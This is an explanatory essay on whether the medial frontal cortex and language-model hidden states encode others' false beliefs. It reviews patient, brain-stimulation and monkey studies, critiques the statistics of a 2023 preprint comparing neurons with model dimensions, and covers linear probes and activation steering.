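G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher, had a rare stroke that destroyed much of the medial frontal cortex on both sides of her brain, including many of the places where imaging studies had found theory-of-mind activity. Bird, Castelli and colleagues gave her five theory-of-mind tests, several of which had activated this area in healthy people (*The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'*, 2004). She got full marks on questions about double bluffs, mistakes, persuasion and white lies. She also put every set of story pictures in the right order, including those that required understanding what the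 characters thought.

She did slightly worse on tests of social awkwardness. She spotted 8 of 10 tactless remarks, which was within the normal range but below the healthy average of 9.5. In another test, she judged that only 10 of 14 accidental blunders would embarrass the person who made them, compared with an average of 13.3. She reasoned that people shouldn't be embarrassed by honest mistakes. This may reflect blunted emotion, but it is little evidence that she couldn't tell what the characters knew.

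The stroke did cause other serious problems. G.T. had a poor memory and sometimes cooked for children who had left home long before. In a planning test that required switching between six tasks, she attempted only two. Bird and colleagues therefore concluded that theory of mind can survive damage that disrupts planning, and that the medial frontal regions she had lost aren't necessary for it. They also suggested that these regions might be needed to acquire theory of mind in childhood but not to use it later. Her case can't test this because she was 62 when she had the stroke.

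This is strong evidence against the idea that the imaging region is indispensable, but it applies less directly to the recorded cells. Bird and colleagues describe damage close to the midline, with some tissue surviving 12 millimetres to either side. The corrected recording sites extend to the edge of the superior frontal gyrus, so G.T. may well have kept the cortex containing cells like those Jamali and colleagues recorded. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of patients, supports the earlier conclusion in a different setting, where people have to anticipate one another's choices.

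Other evidence suggests that damage to the frontal lobes can impair theory of mind. In *The frontal lobes are necessary for 'theory of mind'*, Stuss, Gallup and Alexander (2001) tested 19 patients with frontal damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 14 healthy people. In one task, an experimenter hid a ball under one of five cups behind a curtain, and two assistants then pointed to different cups. Only one assistant had sat where they could see the ball being hidden, and participants had to work out which one in order to choose the right cup. Of the frontal patients, 42% made more errors than healthy people normally do, compared with 15% of the other patients, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the assistants wore clear or blacked-out glasses that the participants had already tried on, all the groups did about equally well.

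In the second task, an assistant who knew which of two cups hid a coin always pointed to the empty one, and kept the coin if the participant chose it. Five of the seven patients with damage to both frontal lobes did poorly, but none of the 12 with damage to only one did. Errors were most closely associated with damage to the right medial frontal lobe. Stuss and colleagues interpret the errors as a failure to infer that the assistant meant to deceive.

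The deception task is a doubtful measure of theory of mind, however. Someone could succeed by learning to choose whichever cup the assistant doesn't point to, without thinking about the assistant's intentions, or fail because they are slow to learn from losing money. Bird and colleagues raise a different problem. Most of the patients with damage to both sides seem to have had head injuries, which often cause damage that scans don't show. Stuss and colleagues excluded patients with evidence of widespread injury, but they may have missed some for this reason.

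Bird and colleagues summarise a study by Rowe and colleagues of a larger group, 31 patients with damage to one frontal lobe. The patients did worse than healthy people on questions about what someone believes and about what someone thinks another person believes. It made no difference whether the damage was medial, lower down or towards the side. Nearly half of the patients had had surgery for epilepsy, and the epilepsy may have changed how their brains were organised long before the operation.

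On balance, frontal damage can impair theory of mind, but there's little reason to think the medial frontal cortex is necessary for answering a question like the one about Tom. There is better evidence that the left temporo-parietal junction is necessary, since patients with damage there have trouble reasoning about others' beliefs.

### Stimulating the region

Researchers can also interfere briefly with healthy brains, using magnetic pulses or a weak current passed through the scalp. *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* describes an experiment in which people did a false-belief task while a current made the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex more excitable. The researchers expected the current to improve performance on this task, but performance didn't change. The current did affect how confident people were in their judgements on a separate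 visual task. It may have been too weak to affect a skill that most adults have mastered, so the result is only modest evidence that the region isn't needed for it.

Martin and colleagues propose a more specific role for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is helping to combine one's own perspective with another person's. *Stimulation of the Social Brain Improves Perspective Selection in Older Adults*, a later paper from the same group, reports that their earlier experiments in young adults found separate causal roles for this region and the right temporo-parietal junction. Arioli and colleagues describe two experiments in which stimulating the posterior medial frontal cortex changed how far people's own perspective, or someone else's, influenced their answers. Magnetic pulses and electrical current had opposite effects. This fits the idea that the region manages competition between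 perspectives, which wouldn't require it to store what the other person believes.

The corrected recording sites also make an older experiment relevant. Costa, Torriero and colleagues (2008), in *Prefrontal and Temporo-Parietal Involvement in Taking Others' Perspective*, applied slow magnetic pulses to the upper side of the prefrontal cortex and to the temporo-parietal junction in 11 people. Pulses to either region on the right side of the brain interfered with how participants handled false-belief stories. The middle frontal gyrus is part of the upper side of the prefrontal cortex, so some of the recorded cells may have been close to cortex that people use for such stories. The sample was small, and the pulses affect too much tissue to show what any particular set of cells contributes.

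### Monkey neurons for self and other

The closest single-cell comparison comes from recordings in monkeys. In *The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others' reward prediction*, Noritake and Isoda (2025) studied reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets. Two monkeys saw the same images, which predicted different rewards. Some dorsomedial prefrontal neurons responded to the recorded monkey's own prediction errors, and others responded to its partner's. Separate groups of neurons responded when rewards were better than expected and when they were worse.

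These results resemble the 2021 finding that a decoder for other people's beliefs fails on the patient's own beliefs. But the monkey neurons seem to be more clearly separated. Noritake and Isoda describe distinct populations, whereas in the human recordings the number of cells selective for both self and other was about what would be expected by chance.

The macaque medial frontal cortex contains both fairly specialised neurons and neurons that change what they respond to. For *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others' choices*, Falcone, Cirillo and colleagues (2017) trained two macaques to take turns with a human. Each monkey had to watch the human's choice and then choose something different. Before the choice, some neurons signalled only what the human was about to choose, while others switched between representing the monkey's choice and the human's. *Coordinate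 transformation approach to social interactions* describes medial frontal neurons that respond to another monkey's incorrect actions.

None of these tasks requires a monkey to ascribe a belief. It can learn which image brings its partner juice, and respond when the juice doesn't arrive, without thinking that its partner expected any. Researchers dispute whether macaques understand false beliefs. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* describes experiments that measured monkeys' surprise at where someone searched for a hidden object and found no sign that the monkeys understood false beliefs. If that is right, an animal can have neurons that track others separately from itself and still lack the concept of belief. Finding such neurons in people would then be weak evidence for that concept. However, the human cells also distinguished false beliefs from true ones,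 which nobody has shown in these monkey neurons.

### Whether anyone has replicated the finding

As of October 2026, no later study seems to have recorded single human neurons during false-belief and true-belief stories, so the 2021 result has no known replications, successful or failed. The monkey experiments support the broader claim that medial frontal neurons can represent others separately from oneself, and imaging supports the claim that false and true beliefs produce different activity in this part of the brain. Neither tests whether about a quarter of the cells there distinguish false beliefs from true ones.

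People with severe epilepsy could take part in a replication, since some have electrodes in their brains for days while doctors look for the origin of their seizures. Davis, Kana and Szaflarski (2025), in *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, describe research on social cognition in these patients as still limited. Doctors can often stimulate the brain through the same electrodes, so researchers could test whether disturbing the area changes what a patient says about Tom.

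## The search for matching units in language models

The 2021 team could record from only a few hundred neurons, and only during surgery. With a language model that anyone can download, researchers can read every number in every layer while the model processes any story they choose. In a preprint of September 2023, Jamali and colleagues used this access to look for units that behave like the neurons from the 2021 study. As of October 2026, the preprint doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. Its three authors have since worked together on *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (Cai, Kfir and colleagues, 2026), which also compares neurons with language models but studies how single neurons support language, not beliefs. The recordings came from patients with epilepsy who were awake and speaking, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find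 Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*.

### Sixteen models and 76 stories

The 2023 study used sixteen models from the Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 families. Ten were small, with at most seven billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and six were large, with 12 to 40 billion. The researchers downloaded them in July 2023, and all are weak by today's standards. The researchers couldn't test stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4, because outsiders had no access to their hidden states.

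Size may not be the only reason the large models did better. All six had received further training on instructions, conversations or similar material, compared with apparently three of the ten small ones. Four of the large models also belonged to the LLaMA family, so the six weren't independent cases.

The researchers adapted 76 stories from the 2021 recordings and arranged them in 38 pairs, each with one false-belief story and one true-belief story. The paper gives their average length as 125 words, but its printed examples have 17 to 29 words, so the figure is probably a character count. Here are three of the pairs, shortened.

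| False-belief story | True-belief partner | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter. It falls on the floor. | Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter. No one touches it. | Where will Charles look for the wallet? |
| Ned leaves and is unaware that the wind blows an apple off a tree. | Ned sees the wind blow an apple off a tree. | Where does Ned believe the apple is? |
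| Mary puts fish in a jewelry box while her son isn't looking. | Mary puts jewelry in a jewelry box, and her son sees it. | What does he expect to find? |

### How often the models answered correctly

To get clear answers, the researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "Charles will look for the wallet on the". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "counter" and "floor", and took the more probable word as its answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

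On false-belief stories, the models were right 52% of the time on average. They did better on true-belief stories (68%) and on questions about where things really were (70%). The large models did better than the small ones on false beliefs, and the best, a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, got 69%.

That is about 26 of 38 stories, which could be luck. A model that guessed would get at least 26 right about 1.7% of the time, so if all sixteen models guessed independently, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one did this well. The lowest score, 26%, is harder to explain by luck. Guessing would produce a score that low only about 0.3% of the time, so this model probably consistently preferred the wrong answer, much like the youngest preschoolers.

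The 70% score on factual questions also makes mistakes on belief questions harder to interpret. If a model often can't tell that the wallet is on the floor, its mistakes about where Charles will look may have nothing to do with beliefs. The surgical patients, by comparison, got about 80% of their questions right.

The researchers checked that the questions didn't give the answers away. Accuracy fell to 47% without the stories and was 55% with the words of each story in random order, so the better models were using something in the stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that other studies have often found that models respond to characters' beliefs in standard stories but lose this ability when the stories are changed slightly.

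### Counting selective dimensions

To search inside the models, the researchers went back to the questions that the patients had heard, such as "Where will Charles look for his wallet?" They scored the models' answers on different texts, so they never observed a model's hidden states while it was producing a scored answer.

They then tested each dimension with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the values. The test compares the dimension's value, averaged over the question's tokens, for every false-belief story with its value for every true-belief story. With 38 stories of each type, that makes 38 × 38 = 1,444 comparisons. If the dimension is unrelated to the type of story, the false-belief value should be higher in about half of them, or 722. The researchers counted a dimension as selective if a result at least that far from 722 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.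 Here, the false-belief value has to be higher in at least about 911 comparisons, or in at most about 533.

For each model, the researchers kept the layer with the largest share of selective dimensions. These layers averaged 3.9% selective dimensions in the large models and 0.6% in the small ones. Falcon-40b, the largest model, had the highest share, 6.3% in layer 25. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters reached 5.6% in layer 19. Some selective dimensions had higher values for false beliefs, and others had lower values. Early layers had few or no selective dimensions, and in Falcon-40b none appeared until after layer 8.

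### Whether these are more than chance would produce

In the human study, 49 of the 212 cells were selective, compared with about five expected by chance. The team found a similar number, 45, with a rank-sum (Mann-Whitney) test.

The same arithmetic, which neither paper does, looks unfavorable for the models. At a threshold of 0.05, 5% of dimensions should pass by chance. The large models average only 3.9%, even in their best layers, and Falcon-40b's 6.3% is only slightly above chance. Taken at face value, these figures give no reason to think that the models contain any selective dimensions.

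However, 5% is the wrong baseline. The Mann-Whitney test assumes that the 76 values are independent, but the stories come in pairs. The two stories about Charles's wallet share most of their words and are followed by the same question. A dimension may therefore have a high value after both wallet stories and a low one after both apple stories. The test treats these differences between pairs as noise, which makes it harder for a dimension to pass.

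Suppose a dimension has the values 2.1 and 2.0 for the false- and true-belief versions of one story, 5.1 and 5.0 for another, and 8.1 and 8.0 for a third. If all 38 pairs followed this pattern, the false-belief value would be slightly higher in every pair, so the dimension would always distinguish the two versions of a story. But the false-belief value would be higher in only 741 of the 1,444 comparisons, far short of the 911 required, because most comparisons are between stories from different pairs.

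So the test can miss real differences, and it also lets through fewer than 5% of irrelevant dimensions. How many fewer depends on ρ, the correlation between a dimension's values for the two stories in a pair. For roughly bell-shaped values, the share that passes by chance is about

P(|*Z*| > 1.96 / √(1 − ρ)),

where *Z* is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If ρ is zero, this gives the usual 5%. It falls to 2.8% for a correlation of 0.2, and to 0.6% for a correlation of 0.5. At 0.8, only about one irrelevant dimension in 85,000 would pass.

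The early layers confirm that the baseline can be very low. Before the first layer, no information from the story has reached the question, so the question's tokens have practically the same values after both stories and no dimension can pass the test. Falcon-40b still had no selective dimensions after eight layers. If 5% were passing by chance, each of those layers would have had hundreds.

This doesn't settle the baseline for layer 25. As attention heads carry more information from the story to the question, the values for the two stories in a pair differ more, even because of trivial differences in wording. The correlation between them falls, and the share of irrelevant dimensions that pass rises towards 5%. The paper doesn't report these correlations, so 6.3% could be ten times the chance level, if the correlation in layer 25 is 0.5, or barely above it, if the correlation is close to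 zero.

Keeping only the best layer makes the results look better than they are. Even if the share varied randomly from layer to layer, the highest share would be well above average. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so they have more chances at a high share by luck, which may explain some of the difference between large and small models.

Dimensions in the same layer are also correlated, so the percentage that pass the test for selectivity can be unreliable even when the layer has thousands of dimensions. If a layer had 8,000 independent dimensions and each had a 5% chance of passing, the share that passed would almost always be between 4.5% and 5.5%. If the dimensions instead rose and fell together in 100 equal groups, the share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

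Researchers could solve all three problems with one procedure. For each pair, they would toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "false" and "true", then calculate the share of selective dimensions in each layer and record the highest. After repeating this thousands of times, they would know how high the best layer's share gets by chance. The 2021 team shuffled labels to set its threshold for neurons, but the 2023 study didn't do this for the models.

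The study did compare its results with those for stories whose words were in random order. On the scrambled stories, the large models had significantly fewer selective dimensions, while the small models showed no significant difference. This is a better comparison than the nominal 5%, because the researchers used the same test and criteria for both kinds of story. It suggests that the large models' selective dimensions aren't just due to chance, although scrambling a story may also change how similarly the model represents the two members of a pair.

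### Decoding the type of story

The decoding results are stronger evidence. For each layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a classifier that combines all the dimensions in a weighted sum, to tell false-belief from true-belief stories. They trained it on three quarters of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 different splits. They always kept both stories of a pair in the same set, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising the training stories.

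It was right 75% of the time for the large models and 81% for Falcon-40b, the best of them. With scrambled stories, accuracy fell to 55% on average across all models. The researchers also averaged accuracy over all of a model's layers instead of choosing the best one, which avoids the selection problem above. The hidden states of the large models therefore very likely contain information that separates the two types of story.

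But the same is true of the small models, where decoding was right 67% of the time. These models had hardly any selective dimensions, and their answers on false-belief stories were at or below chance. The 2023 study describes the feature it found as absent in small models, which may be true of single dimensions that pass its test but not of the hidden states as a whole. A model can apparently carry information about the type of story without being able to work out where Charles will look, which is a reason not to treat decoding as a sign that a model understands beliefs.

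The evidence for a link between hidden states and answers is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. In Falcon-40b, the selective dimensions differed between the two types of story by 0.60 standard deviations on "correctly decoded" trials and by 0.25 on incorrectly decoded ones. The researchers concluded that the dimensions appear to predict the model's performance. But a trial counted as correctly decoded when their classifier identified the type of story, whether or not the model answered correctly. The classifier uses the values of these dimensions, so it does better when they differ more between story types. The human study compared right and wrong answers, but the 2023 study did not do this for any model.

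It does show that models with more selective dimensions tended to do better on false-belief questions. For models that performed above chance, the researchers fitted an exponential curve,

percentage of selective dimensions = *a* exp(*b* × accuracy),

with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 6.1. The uncertainty for *b* is 4.4 in either direction, so the data say very little about how steep the curve is. The printed equation also doesn't match the study's other figures. At the best model's accuracy of 0.69, it gives about 0.67. If that means 0.67%, it's much too low, since the large models averaged 3.9%. If it means 67%, it's more than ten times the highest share in any model.

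Even a reliable correlation across models between accuracy and the number of selective dimensions would be hard to interpret. More capable models are better at following stories, so they may carry more information of every kind from the story to the question. Accuracy and the number of selective dimensions would then rise together even if the models never used those dimensions to answer.

Some of the very small P-values are misleading too. The paper reports P < 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for the difference between decoding intact and scrambled stories. A value that small can only come from treating many results from the same stories as independent evidence. The study used just 76 stories and sixteen models, and repeating the analysis with new splits doesn't add to either.

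### What scrambling the words leaves open

Decoding fell to 55% on the scrambled stories, which contain the same words as the originals. This shows that word order matters. If the presence of "unaware" alone were enough to change the hidden states, decoding should have worked just as well on the scrambled stories.

But putting the words in random order destroys the rest of the story along with the characters' beliefs. One scrambled version begins "her son jewelry Mary looking", and nobody could tell from it what happened to the fish, let alone what the son believes. The comparison shows that the model needs a coherent story, but not which part of the story it needs.

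In the story about Ned, for instance, an attention head might match his name in the question to his name in the story and copy information from the nearby word "unaware". The hidden state would then differ from the one for the partner story, where Ned "sees" the wind. This difference wouldn't require the model to infer that Ned still thinks the apple is on the tree. Scrambling would remove the difference because "unaware" would no longer be near Ned's name.

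The wallet also falls in only one of the two stories about Charles, so a unit that registers whether something has changed could tell them apart. Such a unit would also fail on scrambled text, where it's hard to tell what, if anything, fell. It wouldn't help with the apple stories, since the apple falls in both. But a dimension doesn't have to be right about every pair to count as selective, and a classifier can combine several cues. The paper doesn't report how many of its 38 pairs contain a change in only one story, or how many use words like "unaware" and "sees".

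Testing the classifier on new pairs doesn't remove this problem, because the same cues can occur in the new stories. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a common check on such classifiers, in which researchers retrain the classifier on random labels. If it does nearly as well, it may be memorising examples or exploiting accidental patterns. That check would be of limited use here, because a classifier that relied on the word "unaware" would fail on random labels and still do well on the real ones.

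Better-matched stories are more useful. In the stories that *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) describes, someone moves the object in both versions and only the character's presence differs, so a unit that responds to any change can't tell the two versions apart. *CARD* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, controls for differences in wording. Some of its descriptions contained a clause about what a character couldn't see, and a classifier might have relied on the presence of this clause. The researchers therefore added a matching clause about being able to see to the other descriptions.

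The stories in a pair must differ in some way, since something has to tell the reader whether the character's belief is true, but researchers can vary that cue. If a classifier trained only on pairs like the one about the wallet also worked on pairs like the one about the apple, neither a change in the object's location nor a word like "unaware" could easily explain its success. The 2023 study already had both kinds of pair, so this test would have required no new stories.

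### Controls that only the human study had

The 2021 team used this approach with the neurons it recorded, training a decoder on one kind of story and testing it on others, including stories about false photographs and patients' own imagined mistakes. The model study had no stories about photographs or the model's own mistaken beliefs. In some of its true-belief stories, such as the one about Ned and the apple, a character sees the change, but the researchers didn't analyse these separately from stories in which nothing changes.

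The researchers also left out an easy control. They had written a factual question for every story, such as where the apple is now, but used these questions only to score the models' answers. They could have tested whether the same dimensions separated the two types of story just as well when the story ended with the factual question. If so, the dimensions would be carrying information about the story regardless of whether the model had to predict what Ned believes.

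| | Neurons (2021) | Language models (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Units tested | 212 cells from 11 patients | Every dimension in every layer of 16 models |
| Stories | About 144 combinations of story and question per patient | 76 stories in 38 pairs |
| Activity | Spikes in one second of the question | Average over the question's tokens |
| Threshold | 0.025, from shuffled labels | 0.05, Mann-Whitney test |
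| Selective units | 23% | Best layers: 3.9% on average in large models, 6.3% at most, 0.6% in small models |
| Expected by chance | 2.5% | 5% in theory, but probably less |
| Decoding false and true beliefs | 78%, from selective cells only | 75% in large models, 67% in small models, from all dimensions |
| Correct answers | About 80%, equal for false and true beliefs | 52% for false beliefs, 68% for true beliefs |
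| Photographs | Belief decoder at chance (50%) | Not tested |
| Character sees the change | 77% | Not analysed separately |
| One's own beliefs | Belief decoder at chance (49%) | Not tested |
| Decoding on right and wrong answers | 72% and 56% | Not tested |

The two decoding figures are close, but they measure different things. The 78% comes from cells the team had already picked because they distinguished the stories, and the 75% comes from all the dimensions in one of the model's layers. The human decoder also combined spikes from different patients, while the model's hidden states all came from a single run.

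The percentages of selective units aren't comparable either, even apart from the problems with the baseline. A neuron's firing varies from trial to trial, whereas a model's hidden states are the same every time it processes the same text. With thousands of story pairs instead of 38, many more dimensions would probably pass the test, because even tiny differences would become statistically reliable. The model study reports that its percentages are well below the 23% in the brain, but the size of that gap doesn't mean much.

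### The claim of a striking resemblance

The main resemblance in the 2023 paper is that both systems contain units that respond differently to true-belief and false-belief stories. This is probably correct, but a very simple program could do the same. It could search a story for the word "unaware" and store a 1 if it finds it and a 0 if it doesn't. On stories like the one about Ned, this number would separate false from true beliefs perfectly, but nobody would say that the program resembles the human brain. The same objection would apply to the neurons if the 2021 team had found only this basic difference. The team's case depends on additional controls, which the model study lacks.

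Selective dimensions in the models were most common in middle and high layers and almost absent at the input. Jamali and colleagues liken this to the brain, where theory of mind involves frontal, temporal and parietal areas but hardly any of the regions that first process what we see. But the near absence at the input follows from the design of the experiment. The question is the same in both stories, so responses to it cannot differ until some layers have brought in information from the story. A unit that responded only to the word "unaware" would also have to appear after the input.

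The selective dimensions also occurred in neighbouring layers, which the paper compares to the dense connections between theory-of-mind areas in the brain. But each layer of a language model adds to the hidden state it receives and passes on the total, so a dimension that differs between two stories after layer 24 will usually still differ after layer 25. The same should be true of any information the model carries through its layers, such as whether the story is about a wallet or an apple.

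The strongest claim is that brains and models have converged on a "similar mechanism" for encoding information about beliefs. A mechanism is a series of steps from the story to the answer. Comparing mechanisms would require knowing how each system registers that Ned didn't see the wind, how it keeps his view separate from the facts, and how it uses this to answer the question. Neither study traced any of these steps. The stated purpose of the paper's decoding analysis was to look for a causal relationship between the selective dimensions and performance, but decoding can't show one because it doesn't change the model's hidden states.

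The study didn't directly compare the activity of neurons and models either. It compared percentages and accuracies, which could match even if the two systems responded to individual stories quite differently. The researchers gave patients and models closely matched stories, so they could have checked whether the stories that separated most clearly in the neurons also did so in the models. If the wallet stories stood out in both and the jewelry stories in neither, that would be some evidence that the two systems sort the stories similarly, and the researchers could then test whether differences in wording were enough to explain the similarity.

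## Single units, whole populations and linear readouts

The 2023 study looked for selective hidden-state dimensions, as the 2021 study had looked for selective cells. Comparing dimensions with cells makes sense only if a single dimension is a distinct working part of the model, as a cell is of the brain. This is doubtful because a model could carry the same information and use it in the same way even if different dimensions were selective.

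### Rotating a hidden state

If a hidden state had only two numbers, you could plot it as a point on graph paper. Attention heads and neurons take weighted sums of the two numbers as input, then use other weights to add their output back to the hidden state. You could therefore rotate all the points around the origin by the same angle and adjust the weights to compensate, and the model would give the same answers.

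Suppose the first number is 5 after a false-belief story and −5 after a true-belief story, and the second is 10 when the story is about a wallet and −10 when it is about an apple. Now rotate every point with this rule:

new first number = 0.6 × old first number + 0.8 × old second number

new second number = 0.6 × old second number − 0.8 × old first number

| Story | Hidden state before | Hidden state after |
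|---|---|---|
| Wallet, false belief | (5, 10) | (11, 2) |
| Wallet, true belief | (−5, 10) | (5, 10) |
| Apple, false belief | (5, −10) | (−5, −10) |
| Apple, true belief | (−5, −10) | (−11, −2) |

Before the rotation, the first dimension separates false from true beliefs perfectly, but afterwards neither dimension does. The new first dimension has a value of 11 or −5 for false beliefs and 5 or −11 for true ones, so no single cut-off separates them. The second dimension has the same problem.

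The information is still there, though. A neuron in the next layer that used only the first number, with weights of 1 and 0, now needs weights of 0.6 and −0.8 to produce the same sums for all four stories. For the false-belief story about the wallet, the sum is still 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5. A quarter turn would instead have made the second dimension the selective one.

The number of selective dimensions therefore depends on the direction of the axes. Rotating the axes doesn't change the accuracy of a classifier that combines all the dimensions, because the classifier can adjust its weights to compensate. This is another reason to trust the 2023 study's decoding results more than its percentages of selective dimensions.

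In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated a whole model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced a normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes with one that doesn't, which didn't affect how well the model learned. The rotation made the model's predictions slightly worse, by much less than the difference between two models trained from different random starting points.

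Training alone may produce such rotations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that separately trained models compute the same function with hidden states that differ by what looks like a random rotation. If so, two equally good, separately trained versions of Falcon-40b would have different selective dimensions. However, the evidence comes from very small models, and the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher.

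### Units that do have preferred axes

Neurons inside a layer can't be rotated in this way without changing what the model computes, because each one applies a function to its own weighted sum. Suppose two neurons have sums of −5 and 10, and both set negative values to zero, so they output 0 and 10. Now suppose you first rotate the sums to 5 and 10. Neither is negative, so both stay the same, and rotating them back gives −5 and 10 instead of 0 and 10.

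A brain cell's firing rate can't fall below zero, so its closest counterpart in a language model is a neuron inside a layer. The 2023 study didn't examine these neurons.

The axes of hidden states aren't completely arbitrary either. Tim Dettmers had found that a few dimensions in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than the others. Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer of their model. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would be spread over all of them, with about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size in each, and extreme values would be very rare. They did become rare when the researchers rotated the hidden states at random, so training must have made some of the original axes special.

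The model can work without these special axes. Elhage and colleagues also trained models in which a fixed random rotation separated the hidden state from the layers' computations. These models learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from their hidden states.

The researchers suspected that Adam, the method commonly used to adjust a model's weights during training, was responsible, but they didn't prove it. Adam scales the adjustment to each weight separately, so the result of training depends on which axes the weights refer to. A forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating the weights, training the model and then undoing the rotation gives a different model with Adam but the same one with a simpler training method. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* found that Adam trains models less well after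 their weights are randomly rotated.

None of this shows whether the dimensions that responded to false beliefs were special. Researchers could test this by rotating Falcon-40b's hidden states at random many times and repeating the analysis on the same stories. If the best dimensions separated the stories much more clearly on the original axes than on the rotated ones, that would be evidence that single dimensions matter.

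### More features than dimensions

A model may also represent more features than its hidden state has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the text, such as a character being out of the room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in tiny networks and called it superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the networks' task as compressing a long list of features into a few numbers and then reconstructing the list. If most features are absent most of the time, a network can learn to give each one its own direction, and these directions sometimes form a regular polygon.

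If a network represents five features with two numbers, the features' directions could point to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. Suppose only one feature is present, with a strength of 1. Reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and reading along the other two gives −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative values to zero, only the reading for the feature that is present stays above zero. The method fails when many features are present at once, because their readings interfere.

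In such a network, the first number doesn't encode any single feature, because it changes with almost all of them. A hidden-state dimension that differs between false-belief and true-belief stories may likewise respond to many things unrelated to beliefs. The recorded brain cells are somewhat similar, since whether a cell was selective for beliefs was roughly independent of whether it was selective for photographs. But this kind of mixing is so common that finding it in both models and brains is not evidence that they handle beliefs in the same way.

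### Reading a belief from many units

If features correspond to directions, it is better to look for directions than for single dimensions. A linear probe does this by learning a weighted sum, much like the decoder in the 2021 study. A neuron in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so the model could use whatever a linear probe can extract. A more powerful classifier might itself infer what Tom thinks from the words of the story, and we would then learn little about the model from its success.

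Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The story ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement matches what Noor believes, and another whether it matches the facts.

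| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Fits Noor's belief | Fits the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

The 2023 preprint left open the possibility that the probe simply detects a word like "unaware". This design rules that out, because you need to know both whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement mentions to tell whether the statement fits her belief.

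A weighted sum of these two clues doesn't help either. If seeing the swap scores 1 and missing it scores −1, and almond milk scores 1 and oat milk −1, then the sums for the two "yes" cases have the same total as those for the two "no" cases, whatever the weights. No cut-off can therefore have both "yes" cases above it and both "no" cases below it. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the clues.

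Probes on most attention heads did no better than chance at detecting whether the statement fitted Noor's belief, but probes on some heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Many more heads allowed a probe to detect whether the statement fitted the facts. On some heads, a single probe could detect both.

This is better evidence that a model encodes beliefs than a difference between two types of story. But a model could combine the clues with a rule about words, such as "after 'does not see', go back to the thing mentioned first". *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) randomizes the order in which the possible answers appear, so a rule based on order would fail.

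*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families, using stories from the same collection and probing the whole hidden state. The probes approached 100% accuracy on the facts of the stories, and reached 95% even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Such a high score from a weak model suggests that an easy clue was available, perhaps whether the statement repeated what the story mentioned last.

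Characters' beliefs were harder to decode. The best probes reached about 80% accuracy for the Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 60% for a Pythia model of similar size. Further training on instructions or conversations raised accuracy for the smaller models by up to 29 percentage points.

The readout of beliefs was also fragile. Putting ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered accuracy, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. So did specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Accuracy for the facts stayed at about 95% or higher.

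All these models are now several generations old, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current ones. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later applied the method to models that process images, and again found many attention heads from which a linear probe could read the main character's belief.

### Steering answers with a probe

A probe's weights define a direction, so researchers can also shift the model's internal state along it and see whether the answers change. Zhu and colleagues selected the attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs along the probes' direction for statements that were false but matched the character's belief. As a control, they shifted the same heads' outputs in random directions.

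The table shows how often two models then answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of stories for which the model got only one of the two versions right. The versions have opposite answers, so a model that got only one right usually gave the same answer to both, though it may instead have failed to give a usable answer to one.

| Model | True-belief version | False-belief version | Both versions | Only one version |
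|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, random push | 97% | 33% | 32% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, belief push | 85% | 66% | 58% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random push | 72% | 49% | 40% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief push | 63% | 74% | 38% | 61% |

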